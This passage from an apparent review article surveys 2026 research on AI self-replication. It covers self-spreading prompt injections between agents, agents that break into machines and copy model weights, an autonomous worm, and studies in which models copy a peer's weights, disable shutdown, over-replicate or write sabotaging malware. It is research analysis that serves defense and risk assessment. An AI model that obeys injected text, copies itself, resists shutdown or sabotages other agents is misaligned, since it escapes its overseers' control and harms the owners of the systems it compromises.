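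The researchers also tested four texts that each asked for a specific action, ranging from a mild nuisance to something that could compromise the computer. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the infection rate hardly fell after the second hop. When the study's figures are weighted for two ways agents stored the text, an infected agent passed it on in about half of its meetings, so two or three meetings per infected agent would have been enough to sustain an outbreak. A fifth text, which asked agents to leak secrets, never spread on Haiku despite several attempts to evolve it.

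More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the text into the first agent's instructions, the agent deleted it and warned the agent it was talking to. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although both had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team. A model's resistance seems to depend on the request in the text and the reason given for it, so a single susceptibility score for each model would hide these differences.

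Agents with no task and no defined persona were the easiest to infect. Agents with coding work to do often picked up the text but didn't pass it on to the next agent. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious. When the researchers built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, their method failed to produce any text that spread there by persuasion alone. The one moderate success relied partly on conventional malware.

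### OpenAI's automated attacker

Evolving text with a language model is a fairly crude way to search for attacks, and OpenAI has a stronger one. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in other models. It learns by playing against defending models, and both sides improve during training. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. IT Brief UK reported that GPT-Red could compromise nearly every model it was tried on, including production models up to GPT-5.5.

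On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that this line of work had also turned up self-replicating prompts. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, dates the finding to June 27. OpenAI had deliberately given the attacker an additional goal, to make the target repeat the injection where others could read it, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). The simulated tasks came from OpenAI's training environments and leaned toward those in which an agent uses email, a calendar or similar services.

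The attacks worked on internal research models based on GPT-5.4-mini in the email and file examples, and on GPT-5.5 in an example using the workplace chat service Slack. According to CBINEWS, the attacker in the Slack example was another copy of GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rather than GPT-Red. So finding such an attack did not require a model built for the purpose.

In the Slack example, which OpenAI called "multi-hop", the hops were several messages that one agent read in turn. Cross notes that in all the published examples, a single agent reproduces the text and no second agent obeys it. That is less than one complete hop by the definition used here. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls and reported no real incident. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件*, OpenAI said it published the disclosure because the attack was of a new type.

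Calling this "new" is generous, since Morris II was two and a half years old by then. OpenAI, a leading developer, added evidence that an automated search can find self-replicating prompts that work against its own recent models. 杨 also writes that the models were relatively weak, which is fair for the GPT-5.4-mini versions but not for GPT-5.5, a production model.

In response, OpenAI made self-replication one of the goals that GPT-Red pursues when it attacks models in training. Future models will therefore be exposed to such text before release, and OpenAI expects them to resist it better. Evidence from ordinary prompt injection supports this expectation. IT Brief UK reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, after training against GPT-Red, resisted 99.95% of its direct prompt injections. If self-replicating text in circulation also succeeded no more than 0.05% of the time, each affected assistant would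 have to expose more than 2,000 others for the text to keep spreading. However, the 99.95% figure does not measure resistance to self-replication, and a different attacker might do better than the one the model had trained against.

### How far the text got, and in what form

The 2026 studies addressed different questions, so their headline numbers are not comparable. The table shows the points that matter most for spread in each study.

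| Study | Hops | Different models in one chain | Defenses | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentWorm* | Up to 5 | None reported; models tested separately | Off in the main trials; prompt rules, command limits and sandboxing tested later | Shortened the chains |
| Zha and Wang | 3, including across frameworks | Not reported | Permission limits and a new defense, each on one framework | Text optimized for it held up better; no figures |
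| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Up to 10 | None reported; texts tried on several models | Off by default; a short warning tested | Spread often continued, but the message changed |
| OpenAI | No complete hop | No | No added defense reported | Not at issue without a second reader |

Three hops is a short chain, and a text's message can change over a longer one. Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved their texts on chains of two hops, and many that did well there no longer promoted their original cause after ten. The message changed because agents blended it with their existing personas and retold it in their own words, usually more mildly. For example, a text about American dominance gradually became one about the software that the agents ran on.

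Yet the altered texts kept spreading about as well as before, whereas in *AgentWorm* restating the text weakened it. A text has one part that makes agents forward it and another that carries its purpose, and the first can survive changes that destroy the second. An attacker who wants a particular result has then failed, but defenders still have to stop agents from passing on unwanted text, and a filter looking for the original wording may miss it.

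The texts that kept their message over many hops were mostly ones that agents copied word for word. In longer runs, Papadopoulos and colleagues found some signs that variants that spread better were displacing others, so selection can act on such text without a researcher choosing which variants survive. The population was small and artificial, and almost every agent in it was ready to talk.

Zha and Wang optimized text to survive summaries and paraphrases. The optimized text kept more of its intent than ordinary text did, though strong compression still damaged the exact wording. They report the direction of the effect but not its size, so we can't tell how many additional hops the optimized text would survive.

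### Why a warning worked in one study and rules failed in another

In the most encouraging result in this literature, Papadopoulos and colleagues almost completely stopped the mind viruses by adding a one-paragraph warning to the agent's standing instructions. The warning described mind viruses as "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". Infection rates stayed near zero even when the researchers evolved new texts specifically to infect warned agents. In many conversations, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the text from its own files.

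*AgentWorm* reached a nearly opposite conclusion about written rules. It tested three levels of security instructions taken from templates that OpenClaw users had published. Across the four models in this test, the attack's success rate was 65% with no rules, 55% with general advice to be careful, 53% with an added rule that outside content is data and not instructions, and 37% with explicit protection for the agent's configuration. Each level had 180 trials, so the difference between 55% and 53% is about four trials and is not meaningful. The fall to 37% is real, but at the study's assumed five contacts per cycle, that rate would still allow nearly two new infections per cycle.

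The gap has several possible explanations. The warning mainly protected Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while the rules had to work on MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. The warning also named self-spreading text explicitly, whereas the rules described untrusted content in general or particular files. Finally, mind viruses arrived only in conversation, where an agent has a chance to flag them as suspicious. In *AgentWorm*, attacks through add-ons still succeeded 50% of the time under the strictest rules, compared with 25% for attacks through web pages. Once the text was in the agent's own settings, the model tended to give it the same authority as the owner's rules.

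I would put most weight on the last of these, but nobody has tried the same warning against both kinds of attack, which would be an easy experiment to run. Until somebody does, the near-total immunity has been shown only for persuasive text from one fairly basic search method, mostly on two models. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest testing the warning against stronger methods from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

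Controls outside the model produced clearer results. Limiting which commands an agent could run reduced *AgentWorm*'s overall success rate to zero, but only because an attack had to run a harmful command to count as a success. The agents still kept the text in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the limits, so monitoring only for harmful commands would have missed the spread. Sandboxing, which confines the agent's tools to a temporary container, stopped the worm because the worm's changes to the agent's files were deleted along with the container. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers could read had sandboxing switched on, though files posted on GitHub may not be typical.

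Sandboxing works only if the worm needs those files. When Zha and Wang blocked file writing on one framework, the text could no longer persist but could still propagate. Blocking messages had the reverse effect. Their own defense tracks where stored text came from and keeps untrusted text away from any agent that could act on it. It blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued, but they don't report how many legitimate actions the defense refused or how much it slowed the agents.

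### From test agents to products in use

None of these experiments followed text through a mixed population of real products. For chains with several hops, the published results do not show text passing between agents that ran different models. Assistants in use run on many models, with different tools and permissions, and their developers change them without notice. A text that works on most MiniMax agents may stop spreading when it reaches a Claude Sonnet agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect messages to have more difficulty surviving in a more varied population, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

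The test conditions also made it easier for the text to spread. In the chain experiments, agents started with little to do and were already connected to another agent, with which they could talk for ten turns or more. *AgentWorm* notes that real channels carry other traffic, which makes an injected message less prominent, and that people might notice an odd request to change an agent's settings. It predicts slower spread and lower success at each hop outside the laboratory.

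In other ways, the experiments could understate the danger. The mind viruses' creators found them with a simple search that they did not try to perfect, and GPT-Red's record suggests that a trained attacker finds weaknesses that people miss. Updates may not always favor defenders, since the differences between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that a newer or more capable model is not necessarily more resistant.

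In July 2026 Willison (2026) drew attention to a self-replicating injection that Håkon Måløy had found, which affected Copilot for Word, the AI assistant in Microsoft's word processor. The weakness existed in software that ordinary office workers use, not only in test agents. But one researcher's demonstration in one company's product doesn't show how often the text would have worked on documents in ordinary use, or whether it could have spread to another company's assistant.

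## Laboratory experiments on models copying weights to other machines

A self-replicating prompt spreads to assistants that other people have already set up, whereas a model that copies its weights has to find a machine, get into it and set itself up there. In each of the four main experiments, the researchers supplied part of what the agent needed, such as a password, the target's address, ready-made installation tools or a model running somewhere else. The success rates are hard to interpret without knowing what they supplied.

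### Copying to a machine the agent could already use

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that language models could copy themselves. In a larger study published the following March, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025), they built agents on 32 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 123 billion parameters. They left out commercial models such as OpenAI's o1 because a copied agent that relied on one would stop working whenever the developer switched off the server.

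All trials ran on one physical server with eight GPUs. The agent ran in one container (a software environment that behaves much like a separate computer) and had to set up a working copy of itself in another by moving its files there and starting both the model and the harness. Its instructions included the passkey for the second container, so it did not have to break in. The researchers had left some necessary packages off the list of software to install, so the agent also had to notice what was missing. A trial succeeded if the model and the harness both answered requests in the new container within the time limit, which was two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the rest.

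Each agent had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B did best, with seven successes each. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a fairly ordinary personal computer, had three. Ten trials are too few to rank the models, since seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. There is stronger evidence that success rates rose with the models' scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability (correlation 0.69). No model with an average score below 39 succeeded.

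OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published more reassuring results. Their models completed only a few of the subtasks that replication would require. Pan and colleagues think the developers' harnesses didn't bring out the models' full abilities. Their own harness made the model list what was still missing and plan three steps ahead before each action. But the Fudan task may also have been easier. One successful run took only 32 steps, and much of the task was routine command-line work that models of the time already handled well. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed because the developers published little about their harnesses.

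In a few additional trials, Pan and colleagues made it harder for the agent to copy the model to the second container. The agent deleted existing files when the disk was too full to hold the model, and it shut down other programs that were using the network connections it needed. Pan and colleagues used only one model, Qwen2.5-72B, for these trials and for their example of an agent that copied itself without being instructed to. In both cases, the paper describes individual runs without giving success rates.

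### Breaking in first

The agents in the Palisade experiments had no passkey. Air and colleagues told each agent the address of a web application on another machine, and the agent had to break in through the application before installing anything.

They tracked each run through eight milestones. Four covered the break-in: finding the application, obtaining login details, logging in, and gaining full control of the machine. The other four covered the copying: finding the model's files on the agent's own machine, getting the weights onto the target, starting the inference software there, and receiving an answer from the new copy. The table shows how many runs reached each of three milestones, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

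| Model in control | Model it copied | Runs | Full control of target | Weights on target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
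| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 12 of 36 runs, also of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did.

The Claude and GPT models were tested on copying Qwen's weights, not their own, so the highest figure in the table, Claude's 81%, applies only to the first copy in a chain. The new machine then runs Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which made a working copy in only 19% of its own runs. Air and colleagues included the commercial models to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up.

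Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it was too soon to panic. One of them, Casanova-Mazet, said the trend was what was really new, with the Claude models going from 6% to 81% and the GPT models from 0% to 33% within 12 months. The table shows that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, already gained full control of the target in every run but transferred the weights in only eight of 36. Claude Opus 4.5 usually transferred them and then failed to get a working model out of them. Nearly all of the Claude models' progress was therefore in moving a very large file and configuring inference software, which is ordinary work for a system administrator. Paying customers want models to do this work well, so models will probably keep getting better at it whatever developers do about hacking.

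Claude's success in almost every attempt reflects the easy targets more than Claude's skill. Each application had one easy, undefended flaw. Each also stored login details for the underlying machine where an intruder could read them, which real web applications rarely do. However, the newest model in the study came out in March 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. The experiment doesn't show whether the greater difficulty of real targets outweighs the improvement in models.

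Nobody was defending the network, so the experiment did not test whether anyone would notice the large transfers and busy GPUs. Air and colleagues found that agents moved and configured the model differently from run to run, which makes it harder to write a single rule that detects the process.

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 each succeeded in a third of their runs, but on slightly different tasks, so the equal rates don't establish the claim that Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights, a smaller file, to a machine with one GPU, and it could pass the installation to a second agent that started with an empty context. GPT-5.4 had to move a larger model and do everything in one session.

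To test whether copies could make further copies, Air and colleagues saved the state of a target after a successful run and used it as the starting point for an attack on another machine with a different flaw. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in control, 19% of runs succeeded at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, roughly one starting run in 900 would get through all three hops if no copy had a second try. Copies outside a laboratory could keep trying, so a chain would have better odds than that, even though most individual attempts failed.

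One demonstration in the study used Qwen3.6-27B and four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave the agent in Canada one prompt and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the American machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes per hop, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy could still continue.

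This is good evidence that a chain across real networks is possible, but it doesn't show how often one would succeed. At a success rate of one in three per hop, three hops in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts. The copies also didn't have to search for targets, because the researchers had set up each machine so that the address in the prompt led to the next one.

### A worm that found its own targets

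A month later, a team led from the University of Toronto tested an agent without that help. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released the agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. The agent started with no information about which machines existed or what vulnerabilities they had. It ran for seven days without human intervention, and the researchers repeated the experiment 15 times.

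On average, the worm correctly identified the flaws on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained administrator access to 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4. Its longest chains ran to seven generations. The 23.1 machines are 70% of the network. The paper describes them as 73.8% of the network, but that is their share of the 31.3 machines whose flaws the worm had identified.

Despite these averages, most individual attempts failed. The agent identified the flaw in 82% of its attempts on a machine and gained administrator access in 44%. Once it had access, it started a copy 88% of the time, so about 39% of attempts ended with a new copy. In two-thirds of the failures to gain access, the agent had identified the right flaw and chosen a suitable approach, but its code was faulty. The worm still spread because other copies tried the same machine again.

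The 88% result depended a good deal on tools that Guan and colleagues wrote. On its own, the model kept making errors when it installed software on unfamiliar systems, and many Palisade runs failed at this step too. The tools therefore did most of the installation, and the model stepped in when they had problems.

Even more importantly, the researchers supplied the machines that ran the worm's language model. The paper's summary describes a worm that runs its model on the machines it has taken over, but in the 15 main runs the model ran on a shared pool of machines outside the simulated company, because the team had only 30 GPUs for all the runs together. Each new copy of the worm sent its questions to the model through the copies that had created it, and the answers came back the same way. The harness spread to 20 machines, while the weights stayed in the shared pool. The main result is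 therefore closer to API-only replication than to weight replication, except that the researchers hosted the model themselves.

Guan and colleagues tested weight copying separately, on the five machines in the network that were meant to have GPUs. They gave the agent administrator access to each one, as the Fudan group had given its agents a passkey. In 22 of 32 attempts (69%), the agent set up the model on the machine and started a copy of itself that used that model. In 30 of 32, it at least started a copy that relied on the outside pool. The researchers expect a better harness to close much of the gap.

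No run combined the break-in with the copying of weights. If success at one step were independent of success at the other, about 30% of attempts on a machine with a GPU would have produced a copy with its own model. That is close to the 33% for Qwen3.6-27B in the Palisade study, but the two networks were too different for the similarity to be very meaningful.

The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half of the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. By comparison, the WannaCry worm of 2017, which carried a fixed set of attacks, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. The number of infected machines in the Toronto runs at first grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially, even though every copy could make more copies. This is likely because the pool could answer only about ten requests at a time for each run, so additional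 copies did not add computing capacity. A worm that actually took over GPUs might speed up as it spread, or it might start far more slowly, with only one machine to run the model.

The worm's main advance was that it worked out a different attack for each machine, whereas a conventional worm relies on a few known flaws and stops spreading once they are patched. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended, and the agent gained administrator access to them in 41 of 67 attempts. The harness gave the agent published information about these flaws, including instructions for exploiting them, and the agent had to make the instructions work on a particular machine. Even this ability is worrying, because companies often take weeks or months to install a patch.

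*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* has had little outside assessment so far. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes its evidence as stronger for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation, which seems right. Every machine in the experiment had at least one exploitable flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran security software. The researchers chose not to give the worm any means of concealment, and it left regular traces that a monitoring system could have recognized. So the experiment, which wasn't designed to test covert spread, doesn't show that such a worm could spread unnoticed.

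Guan and colleagues withheld the name of the model, the agent's tools, much of the harness and some details of the results. They informed the Canadian government before publishing, and they are working with the university on a way for vetted researchers to request the code. They plan to release the test network but not the worm. This is a sensible way to publish such work, but it leaves other researchers unable to examine the harness, and the team's main explanation for the result is that a good harness made up for a small model's weaknesses.

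The agent rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts, sometimes to get past security controls on the machine, although nobody had told it to modify itself. The researchers had placed all their containment outside the virtual machines because an agent with administrator access could have switched off any safeguard inside them.

### Spreading without data-center hardware

Machines with powerful GPUs are scarce, and their owners tend to look after them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, dated October 12, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, tested whether a model could self-replicate without such machines. They focus on "weight-based replicators", which carry their model's weights along or download them again from a public site. The term excludes API-only agents. They mention earlier work in which an agent scanned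 a network, broke into a machine and copied the weights across. In the Toronto prototype, those steps came from separate tests.

Their own study also consists of separate tests, and the most detailed press account of them is *Claude团队又搞事*, by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. For a test of computing power, the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for $55 each, with four gigabytes of memory apiece, and divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among them. Each box ran two of the model's layers and passed its result to the next. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. People split the model and installed it, so the test shows that the hardware is sufficient but not that an agent could take it over.

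量子位 also reports an estimate for Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that had more than two million devices at its peak, many of them television boxes like these. In groups of 15, the devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model and together produce 80,000 tokens per second, roughly as much as 40 H100 GPUs. At the measured speed they would produce only about 52,000, so the estimate seems to assume some improvement. Either figure is tiny for two million devices. At the rental prices in the Palisade study, 40 H100s cost between $100 and $160 an hour. Anyone with a credit card could rent more computing than the botnet provides, so the advantage to a replicator would be that nobody has to pay for the devices and no company can cut them off.

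In another test, Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, had to install and run a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on nine types of hardware, including a Mac, a gaming GPU and a small hobbyist board. It succeeded on eight. This is impressive for such a small model, because installing a model on an unfamiliar machine was the step where Claude Opus 4.5 failed most often in the Palisade study, and the Toronto team had to write special tools for it.

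In the end-to-end test, which made headlines, GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, had to spread an eight-billion-parameter model across eight emulated Android devices on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 量子位. The devices required no authentication, so getting in was hardly an obstacle. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound for this reason, and quotes them: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Reuters also reported, in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), that the tests had left out some security steps.

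When each generation of copies passed its debugging notes to the next, the success rate for installation rose from 45% to as much as 84%. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026) likewise reports that agents are getting better at passing improvements to later copies. The weights did not change between generations. Later ones did better because they inherited text, which fits the earlier argument that copied models would evolve mainly through their prompts and notes. This improvement doesn't require selection among random variants, because the agent records what worked and its successor reads it.

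### How far the small-device results go

Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) say the experiments did not show self-replication because they were simplified and the controlling model ran elsewhere. On the definition used here, the critics are right about the end-to-end test, because GLM-5.2 made all the decisions but a different, eight-billion-parameter model ended up on the devices. The Palisade study had the same mismatch between Claude and Qwen.

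Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up. They report that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach GLM-5.2's level on these tests by the end of 2026, and small weight-based replicators may be possible soon after. A single model could then make the decisions and still be small enough to copy to other machines.

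The forecast has less than four weeks left to run and is narrower than the headlines suggested. If it comes true, a small model will be able to pass a simplified test in which the devices are open to anyone. That would be an important threshold, but it wouldn't show how the same model would do against devices that require a password. Memory is also a tighter constraint than the end-to-end test implies. Eight billion parameters at half a byte each would fill all four gigabytes of memory in one of the television boxes, so a real copy would need either a smaller model or several boxes.

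Smaller models can fit on a single cheap device, but they can be unreliable. Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model on a home computer with four gigabytes of memory and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one evening's experiment with an older model.

Pooling boxes solves the memory problem, but a copy spread over 15 boxes stops if any one of them disappears, unless other boxes hold spare parts of the model. If owners unplug or reset 5% of boxes each day, a group of 15 has only a 46% chance of still being complete after one day. 量子位 writes that unplugging a single box would not disrupt the network. That may be true, but it would be a serious problem for the group that box belonged to.

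Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to take days to double. If nothing stopped it, one copy doubling every three days would become about a thousand in a month and fill two million devices, in groups of 15, in around seven weeks. This rate is far slower than in the Palisade study, where each copy took an hour or less. But a hijacked television box may go unnoticed for years, so a slow replicator on neglected devices could keep its reproduction number above one more easily than a fast one on servers that administrators watch.

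In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Engadget), Bonifacic (2026) argues that the threat is less novel than it seems. Kimwolf is evidence for this, since it took over more than two million devices without running a language model on each one. For someone who only wants to hijack television boxes, a conventional program is smaller, faster and easier to hide than one that carries several gigabytes of weights. The model adds the ability to deal with devices that the program's author didn't anticipate. The best evidence for that ability is the test on nine types of hardware, though it covered installation after the agent already had access.

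### Open weights and guarded weights

In three of the four studies, at least some agents set up a working copy of the model controlling them: the Fudan agents, the Qwen agents at Palisade, and the Toronto agent in its separate test with GPUs. Together, these studies show that a model can copy open weights to another machine and run there. The Palisade agents also broke into the machine first, and one of their chains did so three times in a row. The largest models that copied themselves had a little over 120 billion parameters, and the file for Kimi K3 is about 13 times as large as the largest file in the Palisade study. The evidence is therefore limited to models much smaller than the largest ones, even among those with public weights.

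Every agent in these experiments either started with permission to read the files it was going to copy or could have downloaded them from a public site. The hardest task any agent faced with the original weights was finding the right folder. The results therefore do not show that an AI could steal a guarded frontier model.

A model trying to take its own guarded weights would have to get into the machines that store them and move a very large file out of a network whose owner is watching for this. It would then need suitable hardware elsewhere, and perhaps inference software that its developer has never released. Claude Opus 4.6's results only cover the last part of this sequence. They suggest that once a capable model had the weights and a machine to put them on, installation would not delay it for long. To test the earlier steps, researchers could put a harmless file as large as the weights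 behind a developer's actual defenses and have an agent try to get it out, but none of the four groups did that.

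## Unprompted attempts at copying, and what has been seen outside the laboratory

Almost all the agents in the copying experiments had instructions to replicate. To measure whether a model tends to copy itself, rather than whether it can, researchers have to leave out those instructions and put the model in a situation where copying would serve some purpose. The result then depends heavily on how they set up the situation.

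An early example is *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), in which Meinke and colleagues gave models a goal and let them find documents announcing their replacement. Some models copied what they took to be their own weights to another server. Those models are now obsolete, and the prompts strongly emphasized the goal. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) describes a March 2026 study in which Google DeepMind attributed most of the scheming in earlier self-preservation experiments to prompts that stressed the goal's importance. Without that language, which businesses rarely use in real prompts, the risk fell to almost nothing.

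### Making more copies than a task required

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on more ordinary work. In the first of two tests, the agent ran as an online service on a cluster of machines and had to keep its response times acceptable as requests piled up. Its instructions didn't mention replication, but it could reduce the load by starting more copies of its own service with one standard administrative command. Each model had ten trials.

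Starting copies was therefore a correct solution, and Zhang and colleagues counted it against a model only if it started more than the task needed. They report that over half of the models had a pronounced tendency to start too many. Qwen-2.5-72B did so in all ten trials, starting 66 copies in total, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved the problem every time with a total of 20.

In the second test, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available. This time Claude Sonnet 4 started too many copies in 90% of trials, and Qwen-2.5-72B in none. A model's behavior in one test was a poor guide to its behavior in the other. Some of the second test's numbers are doubtful, because the results list zero copies for Qwen-2.5-72B even though it started at least one in 80% of its trials.

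Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a threat to an agent's survival can make it disregard limits, but their evidence is weak. When they told o4-mini not to use any of the cluster's resources, it still replicated in two of ten trials, and in three when they added that failure would lead to its shutdown. They also find that explicit reasoning makes agents more restrained. The first test supports this better than the second, in which Qwen3-32B started too many copies in 70% of trials with reasoning and 40% without. The study's combined risk score is lower for the reasoning version, but the other version's score of 0.85 is higher than the formula allows for a model with its overuse rate.

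The cluster's own software did the copying, and nothing left the cluster. For the commercial models, the new copies still called a model on the developer's servers, as in API-only replication. An agent that starts six copies of a service when two are enough wastes money, as a badly configured scaling program would. The study is good evidence that some agents are careless with a permitted command, but weak evidence that they would try to escape.

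### Saving another model's weights

An experiment by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz came closer to weight exfiltration, although the weights belonged to a different model from the one being tested. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) describes scenarios in which one model had to assess a second model or manage its weight files. If the first model did its job properly, the second would be shut down. Nobody asked the first model to prevent this, and Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts didn't stress the importance of the task either.

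All the models tested sometimes protected the other model. Gemini 3 Pro went furthest, copying the other model's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the shutdown. The researchers repeated the weight scenario in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two harnesses that companies use for real work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights.

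The 97% is a maximum, and small changes to a scenario had large effects. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present, compared with 1% when it was alone. The researchers don't know why models do this, but they suggest several explanations, including role-playing and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training.

In its 2026 assessment of AI companies, METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of this kind. That is reasonable for judging a model's ultimate goals, but the staging matters less for containment, because a model that is only playing a role moves the file just as effectively. A more important limit is that the model was already in charge of the weights and had a server to send them to. Copying a file protects a model from deletion but doesn't start it running anywhere, so even a successful copy falls short of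 weight replication.

### Agents that wrote ordinary malware

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes agents that wrote self-replicating code, but for a different purpose. Three instances of the same Claude model shared a machine, and each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic based the test on behavior it had seen in real use and ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

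The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic calls the result "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". Most episodes with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of these, one agent had first locked the others out.

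This malware fits neither of the two routes. The scripts could run on a machine with no AI, whereas a self-replicating prompt needs an AI assistant to read and obey it. They also didn't carry the model's weights or the agent's defining files, so a copied script could not start another agent. Ordinary malware defenses apply to the scripts.

The test is still informative about motives. The agents had no goal of spreading, and they wrote code that copied itself because doing so helped them finish a programming job. An agent might copy its own weights for a similar practical reason, although that would take far more work than writing a script. Anthropic does not report how many episodes involved self-replicating code rather than other kinds of sabotage.

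### Choosing to copy and obeying a text

For weight replication, propensity means a model's willingness to copy itself. Copying takes many steps, and the model could refuse at any of them. But a person can start the process by telling the model to replicate, as the Palisade researchers did, and the instruction then travels with each copy as part of its prompt. A model's reluctance to copy itself without instructions therefore doesn't protect against someone who wants it to spread. Only its refusal to follow such instructions would help, and that person can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses, or retrain one to comply.

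A self-replicating prompt depends on an AI assistant that readily trusts what it reads and follows the instructions in it. The assistant doesn't need to have the goal of spreading the text, or even recognize that the text is spreading, and may treat the copying as part of handling its owner's mail.

Anthropic measured something close to this in a separate experiment. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could detect the lies only by noticing contradictions. At higher rates, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Claude Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Newer models were generally better at discounting the unreliable source. This is encouraging, but spotting false statements is different from refusing an instruction hidden in an email.

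Making agents more suspicious of everything may help them resist injected text, but it may also make them ignore a colleague who is right. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts pointing to the better one were scattered among them. To do well, agents had to believe a colleague who contradicted the apparent consensus. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models.

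Average behavior tells us a lot about the risk from injected text, but for guarded weights the rare exceptions matter more. Suppose a guarded model tries to copy its weights in one session out of a million, and its developer runs ten million sessions a day. The developer then faces about ten attempts a day, and a single success could put the weights out of its control. An injected text that only one assistant in a million obeys, however, would die out almost immediately.

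### OpenClaw and Moltbook

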